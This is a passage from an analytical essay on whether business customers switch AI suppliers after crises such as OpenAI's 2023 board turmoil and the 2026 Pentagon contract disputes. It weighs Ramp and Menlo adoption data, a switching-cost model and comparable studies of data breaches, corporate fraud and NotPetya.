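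OpenAI's decline started in the year after the crisis, but some suppliers that had no crisis lost a larger fraction of their share. Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI fell from 50% to 27%, losing 46% of its share. The suppliers in the last column, which include Meta, Cohere and Mistral, fell from 31% to 12%, losing 61% of theirs. Buyers were moving toward the companies with the strongest models, and in this period Anthropic and Google were catching up with OpenAI.

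OpenAI also started with an unusually high market share. Rowan Curran, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive that buyers had few other options when ChatGPT first drew excitement. Because OpenAI had half of such a new market, it was likely to lose share as competitors arrived.

The timing of Anthropic's gains fits the release of new models better than it fits the crisis. Menlo Ventures traces the start of Anthropic's rise to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, seven months after Altman's return. Further gains followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and the Claude 4 models that May. Among the firms Ramp tracks, only 4% paid Anthropic in January 2025, 14 months after the crisis. Ramp dates the first large jump to March 2025, when the share reached 7%. OpenAI's share of these firms was still growing in December 2025, when it reached 36.8% in the figures as first published.

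Anthropic's lead was also widest in programming, where Tully and colleagues put its market share at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%. Distrust of OpenAI's board should have affected all kinds of work about equally, whereas a better model for writing code would produce the uneven pattern that Menlo found. A 2026 survey of 100 large companies by the venture capital firm a16z also suggests that customers chose Anthropic for its models. It found that 75% of Anthropic's customers were using its newest and most advanced models, so they had not simply signed up as a precaution and left their accounts unused.

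The best evidence that the crisis drove some customers away is Menlo's 2024 survey, which asked organizations why they had changed models. The most common reason was security and safety, at 46%, followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%) (quoted in Willison, 2024). If "safety" included the risk that a supplier might collapse, the crisis could partly explain that answer. It more likely meant the protection of company data and the behavior of the model, which were buyers' main worries about AI before the crisis as well. Respondents could choose several reasons, and the four percentages are so close that their order means little.

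Few customers left OpenAI. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures found that 11% of the people building on AI models had changed supplier in the past year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had changed nothing. OpenAI's share fell mainly because it won less of the new spending. Menlo estimated that spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion in 2024 to $12.5 billion in 2025. Its market shares imply that OpenAI's API sales rose from roughly $1.2 billion to $3.4 billion, but that OpenAI took only about 24% of the added $9 billion, while Anthropic took about 46%.

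Menlo's investment in Anthropic is a reason for caution about the size of these shifts. Its competitor a16z has invested in OpenAI, and a16z's survey found that 78% of chief information officers were using OpenAI's models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* (2026). The two findings don't conflict, since many companies pay both suppliers, but each investor chose to publicize the measure on which the company it had backed did best.

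The crisis may have driven customers away by making OpenAI's products worse. Altman said in November 2023 that OpenAI hadn't lost a single employee. During 2024 Murati and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both left, and late that year the Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran called the continued upheaval and loss of key talent a concern. If these departures delayed better models, customers who switched to Claude for its performance were indirectly reacting to the crisis. Purchase data can't show whether this happened, and competitors would have wanted to hire OpenAI's researchers even if the board had dismissed no one.

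### Adding a second supplier

The response most likely to have lasted was buying from several suppliers. In January 2024 the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by The Stack, reported that executives at OpenAI's customers were increasingly looking to use other companies' technology as well, to protect themselves from trouble at any one supplier. This was an easy precaution because customers could take it without leaving OpenAI.

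The Journal's two main examples were companies that already had other options. Walmart held meetings to remind its technology staff to use its internal platform, which can run models from several suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Companies Diversify AI Sources After OpenAI's Management Upheaval*. But a Walmart spokeswoman said the company had always aimed to work with many models. Doug Merritt, who runs the cloud networking company Aviatrix, immediately checked whether his firm's AI tools depended on OpenAI and found that they already used other models too. "We're still using ChatGPT," he said, in the passage reproduced in Aviatrix's *OpenAI Turmoil Pushes Customers to Diversify* (2024). The Journal described the crisis as reinforcing an existing trend.

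Large companies were testing a wider range of AI models that winter. Wang and Xu (2024) interviewed dozens of corporate leaders and surveyed 70 more for a16z's *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI*. About six months earlier, most companies had been experimenting with one model, usually OpenAI's, or at most two. By March 2024, all of them were testing several. The leaders wanted to match models to tasks, avoid dependence on one supplier and take advantage of new releases quickly. Wang and Xu do not mention the board crisis, although it happened in the middle of those six months. Because a16z was an investor in OpenAI, the omission is only weak evidence that the crisis didn't matter.

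Ramp's data on smaller firms show more precisely when the change happened. The table gives the share of OpenAI's customers on Ramp that also paid Anthropic.

| Month | Also paid Anthropic | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2024 | 3% | Six weeks after Altman's return |
| March 2024 | 13% | Anthropic releases Claude 3 |
| September 2024 | 22% | Three months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| January 2026 | about 43% | |
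| April 2026 | about 71% | |

The 2024 figures are from Ramp (2024), and the 2026 figures are calculated from Ramp's published shares. For January 2026, Axios reported that 79% of OpenAI's users also paid Anthropic. That is impossible, because 35.9% of Ramp's firms paid OpenAI and only 19.5% paid Anthropic, so at most 54% of OpenAI's customers could have paid both. Axios probably reversed the two companies. If 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, then 15.4% of Ramp's firms paid both, which is 43% of OpenAI's customers. The April figure follows from Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), which found that 52% of the firms using either company used both.

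Six weeks after the crisis, only 3% of OpenAI's customers on Ramp were paying Anthropic, including those that had started before November. Small firms can open an account in minutes, so a rush to Anthropic in November should have been visible by January. The share quadrupled within about three months, when Anthropic released a better product.

The first accounts were also small. Firms that paid both OpenAI and Anthropic spent an average of $749 with Anthropic in September 2023 and only $324 in May 2024. Ramp attributes the drop to cheaper models, but many new customers who were only trying Claude would also have lowered the average. Average spending settled at about $460 after Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. The small accounts are consistent with hedging as well as curiosity, because a firm that wants a backup supplier may spend very little on it.

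Large companies could have reacted more slowly than Ramp's customers because they may need months to approve a supplier. Some would have chosen Google or Cohere. Menlo's 2024 survey found that companies typically used more than three models, but it took place a year after the crisis, and there had been several major releases in between.

Comparing OpenAI's direct customers with those that bought the same models through Azure could provide better evidence. Both groups had access to the same new releases from Anthropic and Google, but only the direct customers lacked Microsoft's promise to keep the service running. If the crisis led firms to diversify, direct customers should have added a second supplier faster than Azure customers between late November 2023 and the release of Claude 3 in March 2024. ETR's comments suggest that some Azure customers also lost confidence in Microsoft, which would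 make the estimated effect too small. Azure's customers were probably larger companies too, so the comparison would have to account for their slower purchasing.

Records of how firms used the second supplier would also help show why they added it. A company worried that OpenAI might collapse needs another model that can take over the same work, whereas a company looking for quality will send programming to one model and customer service to another. Wang and Xu did find such precautions against losing a model, with most companies designing their software so that they could change models easily and some testing their instructions on other models in advance. The leaders attributed this to their experience of depending on cloud providers and to how quickly models were improving.

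Contracts might provide the clearest evidence of the crisis's effect. Alexander Kirss of Gartner said during the crisis that companies rarely write the risk of a chief executive's departure into a supplier contract, and Wong said Gartner had advised clients to start with smaller purchases. If OpenAI's customers began to demand a right to cancel after a change of leadership, or signed for smaller amounts at their first renewals in 2024, the crisis would be a much more likely cause than any model release.

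## Did the disputes over Pentagon work change which AI companies businesses pay?

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. In late February 2026 Anthropic refused and OpenAI signed an agreement. The department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and campaigners called for a boycott of ChatGPT. Both disputes were over policy, and neither involved proven misconduct like Boeing's misleading of its regulator.

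### The contract terms and the court rulings

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the appeals court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

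The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to make the department obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Hegseth made the supply-chain finding on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to run weapons without people in control, and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democracy.

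OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. Altman argued that a deal would help calm the dispute, and OpenAI said the contract still ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics replied that these limits depended on how the government read the law. Altman soon admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement.

The courts have split over Anthropic, partly because the department relied on two different laws. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one of the designations in the spring, and on 27 August the court ruled it unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The court also found that it violated the company's right to free speech, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to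 one, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the government.

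### What Anthropic told the court, and what it earned

Anthropic said in court filings that more than 100 enterprise customers had expressed doubts about working with it and that some had paused deals. It forecast that its losses from the designation could reach billions of dollars. More than 100 OpenAI customers reportedly contacted Anthropic during OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, but few seem to have left OpenAI.

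Anthropic's evidence is better in one respect, since a company that misleads a court takes a serious risk. But to have a judge suspend a government action before trial, a company must show that it faces harm that money could not later repair. Anthropic therefore had good reason to present the most pessimistic forecast it could defend.

Some of these customers may also have had little choice. The designation covered work by the department's contractors as well as its own staff, so a contractor that took Claude out of its military projects was following an order. The department itself said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. As with the grounding of the 737 MAX, these losses are weak evidence of what customers would have chosen.

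Anthropic's revenue rose sharply over the same months. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 (You and Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, Epoch AI newsletter, 2026) and reached $47 billion in late May (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, an annual pace of $68 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

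Those figures rule out a collapse, but growth this fast could hide the loss that Anthropic forecast. At its pace in April and May, the company could have replaced $5 billion of lost annualized revenue in under three weeks.

Shortages of computing power make revenue an even weaker test. When publishing its February figures, Ramp wrote that Anthropic was turning away revenue because it could not serve all its customers. If a worried bank had cancelled, Anthropic could have sold the same capacity to a customer it had been limiting, and its revenue would hardly have changed. The loss would appear in revenue only after supply caught up with demand.

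Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). By then some customers that wanted to leave in March would have reached the end of their contracts, so the slowdown could partly be a delayed effect of the disputes. Falling prices are a more obvious cause. According to Ramp, the average price businesses paid per million tokens (the pieces of text by which AI companies bill) had fallen 41% from its March peak by early autumn.

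Anthropic still warned in its share prospectus that the fight could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Lawyers write such warnings to cover whatever might happen, so this is weak evidence that customers had done any of these things. But if customers obtained extra protections without reducing their spending, the harm to Anthropic would not show up in revenue or adoption figures.

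### Monthly adoption, before and after

Because Ramp changed its method in June 2026, the table gives April twice.

| Month | Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Old | 16.7% | 36.8% | – |
| January 2026 | Old | 19.5% | 35.9% | – |
| February 2026 | Old | 24.4% | 34.4% or about 35.4% | under 2% |
| March 2026 | Old | 30.6% | 35.2% | – |
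| April 2026 | Old | 34.4% | 32.3% | – |
| April 2026 | New | about 38.5% | about 39.6% | – |
| May 2026 | New | 41.0% | 39.5% | – |
| June 2026 | New | 42.4% | 39.5% | about 3.1% |
| July 2026 | New | 43.5% | 39.7% | 4.0% |
| August 2026 | New | 43.5% | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| September 2026 | New | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.1% |
| October 2026 | New | 44.8% | 40.6% | 6.3% |

The old-method April figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026). The new-method April figures are May's figures minus the changes Ramp announced with them. June's figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), July's from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, and October's from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). August's figures are revised. SpaceXAI's June share is its July share minus the published change.

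On the new method, Anthropic gained about 6 points between April and October, and OpenAI gained 1.

Anthropic gained 4.9 points in February, its largest monthly gain until then, and OpenAI lost 1.5, the largest monthly loss Ramp had recorded for any AI model company. Almost all of this change came before the dispute. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on the 26th, two days before the month ended, and a firm that had paid for ChatGPT earlier in the month still counted as a customer even if it cancelled on the 28th.

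Ramp's commentary on those figures obscured the order of events. It suggested that Claude was becoming a badge of identity for culturally aware people, and mentioned a senator and a pop star who had started using Claude after OpenAI's agreement. That may have happened among consumers, but it can't explain business payments from the first three weeks of February, which came before the agreement.

March is the first month in which the data could have shown a boycott or businesses leaving Anthropic. Anthropic gained 6.3 points, a new record. OpenAI rose or fell slightly, depending on which February figure is right. Ramp had announced a 1.5-point fall for OpenAI in February, which implies that it had 34.4% of firms that month, so its 35.2% in March was a rise of 0.8 points. But Ramp's March release put the February gap between the companies at 11 points, which implies about 35.4% for OpenAI in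 February and a small fall in March. Ramp probably revised the February figure upward. Either way, OpenAI did not lose many business customers in the first full month after its agreement.

How much the dispute affected Anthropic's March gain depends on how much Anthropic would have gained without the dispute. Anthropic gained 2.8 points in January and 4.9 in February. If it would have gained 4.9 again in March, the dispute added 1.4 points, or about 1,000 of the roughly 70,000 firms Ramp then tracked. If the monthly gain would have risen by another 2.1 points, to 7.0, the dispute reduced it by 0.7. Two earlier months are too few to show which estimate is closer, so it is unclear whether the dispute helped or hurt Anthropic.

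Under the old method, OpenAI lost 2.9 points in April, which means that at least 8% of its customers stopped paying that month. Ramp had found in January that each company was losing about 4% of its customers a month, so OpenAI's cancellation rate would have had to at least double. A fall that steep would be the best evidence in Ramp's data that the agreement hurt OpenAI.

There are two reasons to doubt that a boycott made OpenAI lose customers. First, small firms on monthly plans could have cancelled in March, so a boycott should have reduced OpenAI's share more in March than in April. Second, Ramp's June change of method added 7.3 points to OpenAI's April share and 4.1 to Anthropic's, which implies that the old method had missed nearly a fifth of the firms that paid OpenAI. If some firms moved from ordinary subscriptions to enterprise contracts that spring, the old method could have counted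 them as lost. Ramp's posts do not restate March on the new method, but the St. Louis Fed, which plotted Ramp's series in October, wrote that OpenAI had "leveled off" since late 2025 and did not mention a sharp drop.

The new method also changes who was ahead in April. Ramp announced in May that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in April, and in June it said Anthropic was "remaining the leader". But its revised figures put OpenAI about a point ahead in April, so Anthropic took the lead in May.

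An IDC survey of more than 1,000 organizations in March found the opposite of Ramp's data, according to the newsletter The Changelog (2026). The leader may differ because IDC's respondents and Ramp's card customers are different groups. The survey also gives little evidence of what organizations did after March.

The appeals ruling of 25 September, which the government won this time, was a second threat to Anthropic's business. Yet the share of Ramp's firms paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in October, more than in August and September combined. Neither the designation nor the ruling seems to have frightened many of these firms. But they are probably the wrong firms to watch, because Ramp's sample leans toward young technology companies, and the customers with the most to fear are those that sell to the government.

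Federal contract awards are public, so Ramp could compare its customers that hold defense contracts with similar customers that don't. If the contractors stopped paying Anthropic in March while the others kept signing up, the designation would be the likely reason. But unless Ramp left out the firms whose contracts the order covered, the comparison would not separate firms that had to stop from firms that chose to.

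### The ChatGPT boycott

US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295% in one day after OpenAI's agreement, to almost four times the previous day's number, but few users delete the app on a normal day. If one user in 1,000 normally does, a 295% jump means about four in 1,000. Even several such days in a row would remove only a small share of ChatGPT's users.

Deleting a phone app also doesn't cancel a subscription. An employee who objects to military work can delete the app from her phone while her employer keeps paying for her account. Many businesses use OpenAI's models through a browser, a coding tool or their own software instead.

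The boycott could more easily have spread to very small firms, where the person angry at OpenAI may also hold the company card. Ramp's sample includes many such firms, and its March figures show no sign of a boycott. A modest effect could still have gone unnoticed. In an ordinary month, about 1.4% of Ramp's firms cancel OpenAI, and new customers replace them. If the boycott had raised those cancellations by a quarter, OpenAI's share would have been about 0.4 points lower, well within the uncertainty in February's figure.

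OpenAI's revenue also kept growing. Its annualized revenue was more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier, according to You and Bye. These figures include revenue from consumers, the group that boycotted, so a large and lasting loss of paying users is unlikely. As with Anthropic, the figures can't rule out a smaller loss.

### Coding tools, prices and capacity

Anthropic was already winning customers before the dispute, most likely because of its coding product. Axios reported on 11 February that the product had gone viral earlier in the year and was driving adoption. In February, Anthropic won about 70% of its direct contests with OpenAI among firms buying AI for the first time. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October.

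The pattern across industries fits this explanation, since software firms have the most use for a coding tool. In March Anthropic led OpenAI among firms in information (63% to 54%), finance (52% to 46%) and professional services (47% to 44%), and OpenAI led everywhere else. But staff at software firms may also have cared more about the Pentagon dispute than builders or restaurant owners did, so the industry figures alone don't distinguish between the two explanations.

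Ramp judged OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to be roughly comparable to Anthropic's Claude Code and cheaper, so a buyer who cared only about cost would have chosen OpenAI. Anthropic's lead therefore needs another explanation, such as quality, habit or reputation. Kharazian leaned toward reputation, but engineers may have preferred Claude Code for qualities that benchmarks do not measure.

New models explain less of the changes in 2026 than they did in 2024. Anthropic's monthly gains shrank from 1.4 points to 1.1 and then to almost nothing after it released Claude Fable 5 in June. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month. The US government had also briefly blocked its release, which reminded customers again that an official decision could interrupt their supply. But OpenAI gained only 0.2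 points in July.

Limited capacity probably held back Anthropic's adoption more than the dispute did. Its customers faced usage limits on every plan in February and frequent outages in the spring, but its share still grew. Ramp expected a deal for SpaceX computing power to ease the shortage. Some of the spring's growth may have been demand that Anthropic had turned away earlier. If so, the timing of that growth depended on when the company could add chips.

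Price changes can move spending shares by more than any plausible effect of the dispute. In the week ending 23 October, Anthropic took 60.5% of token spending among the firms in Ramp's separate tracking product, up from 51.3% four weeks earlier, mainly because OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42% while Anthropic's fell by 16%. Anthropic's share of tokens used rose by only 3.7 points. The increase in its spending share could be mistaken for businesses moving to Anthropic in response to the appeals ruling.

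Many firms bought from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so one that disliked OpenAI's Pentagon agreement could give Claude more of its work without closing its ChatGPT account. Ramp reported in May that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier, but given this overlap, many of them may have kept their old supplier.

### SpaceXAI and Grok

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had scandals over its own chatbot, Grok. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages praising Hitler. In January 2026 people on Musk's social network X were using it to make sexualized images of real women and children without their consent, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. Later in 2026 SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 without any safety information, which may have broken the law, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. The company also received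 an F on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

Business adoption of SpaceXAI more than tripled between February and October, from under 2% of Ramp's firms to 6.3%, including a gain of 2.2 points in October alone. Before the summer of 2026, its fastest monthly growth had been in July 2025, the month of both the antisemitic posts and the release of Grok 4. The new model evidently attracted more firms than the posts drove away.

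The image scandal may still have reduced SpaceXAI's sales. Ramp's adoption figure for the company stayed below 2% in February, while Anthropic's rose by five points. Some firms may have ruled Grok out because of the images, though others had little reason to consider it until SpaceXAI offered a stronger coding product. Kharazian, who compares the company's path with Anthropic's, attributes SpaceXAI's later rise to that product, a popular consumer agent called Grokbot and a large supply of computing power.

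Most of the new accounts seem to be small. SpaceXAI received 2.2% of token spending in the week ending 23 October, slightly below its share four weeks earlier, even though the share of firms paying it had jumped. The spending figure comes from a smaller sample and leaves out subscriptions, but it suggests that many firms were trying Grok alongside a main supplier. They could do this for the price of a few seats, and companies with strict supplier policies may not have been among them.

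## Why do most business customers stay, and what makes them leave?

Most customers in these episodes stayed, including some that had said they might leave. Leaving reduces a customer's risk, but the move often costs more than that reduction is worth.

### The arithmetic of leaving

A customer gains by leaving if

Δp × L × T + Q > S

where Δp is the rise in the yearly chance of a serious disruption, L is what a disruption would cost the customer, T is the number of years the customer looks ahead, Q is the value of any gain in quality from the new vendor, and S is the switching cost.

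Suppose a disruption would cost a company $5 million, and a scandal at its software vendor raises the yearly chance of a disruption from 1% to 4%. That adds $150,000 a year to the company's expected losses, or $450,000 over three years. Moving to an equally good rival with a 1% risk would cost $800,000 in programming, retraining and overlapping subscriptions. The company should stay, even though its risk has quadrupled. Moving would pay for itself within three years only if the yearly chance at the current vendor rose above about 6.3%.

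The same company might sensibly buy from a second vendor. If keeping a rival's product ready costs $100,000 and halves the added loss, the company saves $225,000, for a net gain of $125,000. It then has less reason to leave, because leaving could avoid only the remaining $225,000 of added loss. This fits the behavior of OpenAI's customers, many of whom eventually paid Anthropic as well.

These figures are invented, and no real buyer knows the chance of a disruption so precisely. The table changes one assumption at a time.

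| Situation | Expected loss avoided by leaving | Cost of leaving | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic case | $450,000 | $800,000 | Stay |
| Eight months left on a contract worth $500,000 a year | $450,000 | $1,133,000 | Stay |
| The rival has no room for a year | $300,000 | $800,000 | Stay |
| The scandal raises the rival's yearly risk too, to 3% | $150,000 | $800,000 | Stay |
| A reseller's guarantee limits the damage to $1 million | $90,000 | $800,000 | Stay |
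| A new customer that has not chosen a vendor | $450,000 | None | Buy from the rival |
| The yearly chance of disruption rises to 50% | $2,450,000 in the first year | $800,000 | Leave |

Leaving in the middle of a contract costs more because the customer has to pay the old vendor and the new one at the same time. That extra cost disappears at renewal, so departures should cluster around then. Some contracts make leaving easier, such as the aircraft orders that airlines could cancel without penalty once Boeing was a year late.

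Customers gain less by leaving when the rival is short of capacity, because they still bear the higher risk while they wait. Airbus had a queue of about 11 years in 2025, and Anthropic was turning business away in early 2026. Moving to a rival with the same weakness doesn't reduce the risk either. If a scandal convinces buyers that every vendor has become riskier, they have less reason to switch and more reason to put off buying the technology, which would be a category effect.

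Resale through a trusted company reduces the loss itself, as Microsoft's promise to keep OpenAI's models running did for Azure customers.

Vendors can also pay customers to stay. For example, a customer that could switch for only $300,000 ought to leave, but a discount of a little over $150,000 would be enough to keep it. That is about 10% of a three-year contract at $500,000 a year. CrowdStrike's free modules probably kept some customers this way. As with Boeing's discounts, some of the money probably goes to customers who never meant to leave, because the vendor usually can't tell which ones are bluffing.

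The model leaves out the personal risks to the managers who decide whether to switch suppliers. A manager who keeps a disgraced supplier will take the blame if it fails again, while one who approves an expensive move has to justify the cost. Which pressure is stronger probably varies from firm to firm.

### Harm to people other than the buyer

The L in the inequality covers only the buyer's own losses. For Facebook's advertisers after Cambridge Analytica it was zero, however much they disapproved.

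In VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo tested this idea with an event study of British companies that the Financial Services Authority or the London Stock Exchange had punished between 2001 and 2011. The British authorities made a single announcement at the end of each case, including the fine and any compensation, whereas news of a case in the United States tends to leak out over several years. The researchers measured the abnormal fall in the share price over the three days around the announcement, then subtracted the fine and compensation to estimate the loss of reputation.

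Firms' market value fell by nine times the financial penalty on average, entirely because of cases in which the firm had wronged its customers or investors, for example by mis-selling financial products. The announcement had no effect on the share price when the victims did not trade with the firm, as in tax evasion or environmental crime.

The study groups customers with investors, so some of the loss may have come from investors demanding better terms rather than customers buying less. Still, the gap between the two kinds of case is hard to explain if buyers punish wrongdoing for its own sake. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and the sexualized images people made with Grok mostly concerned people other than the firms paying for the software.

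### Shoppers after a data breach

Stealing a shop's card records harms its customers directly, so data breaches ought to provoke a stronger reaction. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018), in *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior*, studied a retailer that sold through several channels, only one of which was breached. They used difference-in-differences on each customer's transactions before and after the announcement to compare customers whose information was stolen with those whose information was not.

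The affected customers cut their spending significantly. Many also moved to the retailer's other channels, so the company lost less than sales in the breached channel alone would suggest. The most regular customers reduced their spending least.

The reaction may also be short-lived. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* examines several breaches in India. After a breach at a food delivery platform, digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash payments, but the gap had closed three months later. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had weaker effects. Part of the 9% drop presumably came from people who kept ordering food but switched to cash.

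Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for lost sales at Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain, after criminals stole 56 million card numbers from it in 2014. The breach affected every store, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The researchers instead compared customers who had a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, within three miles with those who didn't, reasoning that angry customers could switch much more easily if a Lowe's was nearby.

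Researchers studied 20 weeks of debit-card sales at 302 stores, 188 of them close to a Lowe's. After news of the breach broke, sales at those 188 stores did not fall relative to sales at the other 114, with an estimated difference of zero. The researchers concluded that laws requiring companies to disclose breaches may not work, because disclosure does not reduce the companies' revenue.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The standard error on the sales estimate was about 9%, so the study can't rule out a drop of as much as 16% in sales at the exposed stores. The estimate for visits is more precise and excludes a fall of more than about 5%. Five percent of Home Depot's store sales would have been roughly $4 billion a year. The study rules out a mass departure of customers, but it could easily have missed a loss of that size.

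Continued custom is also weak evidence of trust. Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* warns companies that people may keep using a platform after a breach because leaving is burdensome. In *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues (2023) likewise advise against expecting many people to change provider when they receive a breach notice.

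### Companies that bought from frauds

The best evidence that business customers punish misconduct comes from accounting fraud. Johnson, Xie and Yi (2014), in *Corporate fraud and the value of reputations in the product market*, began with 2,645 US shareholder class actions from 1996 to 2009. They kept the accused firms that had a large identifiable customer and matched each with another firm that had a large customer, was in the same industry, and was similar in size and profitability. This left 168 pairs.

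They then tracked whether the relationship with the large customer ended, what share of the firm's sales went to that customer, and what share of the customer's costs went to the firm. The fraud firms did worse than their matches. CFA Institute's *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014), a summary for investors, gives the average costs.

| Cost to the average fraud firm | $ million |
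| --- | --- |
| Government fines | 1.89 |
| Class-action settlements | 11.72 |
| Lost sales | 104 |
| Higher selling and administrative costs | 138 |

Together, the last two items are about 18 times the fines and settlements. They are estimates of the total loss in the firm's value, because sales stayed lower and costs stayed higher for years.

More than half of the damage came from higher costs. Some of this must be spending to keep wary customers or win new ones, as when CrowdStrike spent money on its customers after its outage. But the accounting category also includes lawyers and new financial controls, so customers don't account for all of the increase.

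The sales figure may be too high. The researchers matched firms on the profits they reported in the year before the lawsuit, and a firm that is faking its accounts often overstates its profits. Its match would then be a healthier business, which would probably have done better over the next few years even if nobody had discovered the fraud. Johnson and colleagues considered the related possibility that customers were reacting to bad news about the firm's finances, but concluded that the damaged reputation was responsible. The two effects are hard to separate completely, since a supplier that has lied about its accounts is also more likely to go bankrupt.

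*The economic consequences of financial fraud* (Xin, Zhou and Hu, 2018) found a similar pattern in 294 cases of Chinese regulators penalizing a company between 2004 and 2012. Compared with similar firms, the offenders' sales fell by 11.9% to 17.1% in the three years after the punishment, and sales to their five largest customers fell by 43.9% to 55.1%. Big customers evidently reacted far more strongly than the rest. A large buyer can afford to investigate its suppliers and has others competing for its business, so switching costs it little relative to what it spends.

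Large customers may also prevent some misconduct. Su, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Major Corporate Customers Deter Supplier Misconduct?* that firms which depend on a few big buyers break the rules less often, and that misconduct declines after a firm acquires a major customer. If the suppliers with the most to lose behave better, studies of scandals will tend to cover companies whose customers were least likely to leave.

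### Companies whose suppliers stopped working

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, malicious software that destroyed data on the computers it reached. The software also spread around the world through the Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx had to stop or drastically reduce their operations.

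*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight listed companies that the NotPetya malware had shut down, which together reported losses of about $1.8 billion. It used a database of almost a million supply relationships to compare those companies' customers with similar firms that had no link to them. The customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion, about four times as much as the companies NotPetya hit directly.

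Profits at the affected customers fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to their assets, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), the researchers' own summary. Almost all of the loss fell on customers with four or fewer suppliers in the industry concerned, whose profits dropped by 2.2 to 2.9 points. Customers with five or more had no measurable loss, which is strong evidence that a second vendor is valuable when the first one fails.

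The customers then slowly changed suppliers. Within six months they had formed 13% to 15% more new relationships in the failed supplier's industry than similar firms had, but they were not yet ending more relationships. In 2018 they ended relationships at a rate about 15% to 20% higher than the comparison firms. Most of that difference disappeared when Crosignani and colleagues left out relationships with the failed suppliers, so the customers were mainly dropping the suppliers that had failed them. In the 2023 version of the study, Crosignani and colleagues add that the new suppliers tended to have better cybersecurity.

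The order of events makes sense if adding a second supplier makes it cheaper to leave the first. In the earlier example, a customer that has bought from a second vendor can avoid only $225,000 of added loss by leaving the first, so moving isn't worth the $800,000 cost. But its staff gradually learn the new product and connect it to the company's systems. If that work cuts the cost of finishing the move to $200,000, leaving becomes worthwhile. A company might therefore add a supplier in the month of the crisis and leave the old one more than a year later, when few people would connect the two decisions.

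This is a reason for caution about the AI cases, because their records are short. Ramp's data, for example, cover only eight months after the Pentagon disputes began. But NotPetya stopped suppliers' work for days or weeks and cost their customers a lot of money, whereas OpenAI's board crisis interrupted nothing. The supply database also records only whether a relationship exists, not its size, so some of the relationships that customers ended may have been small.

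### Arthur Andersen, 2002

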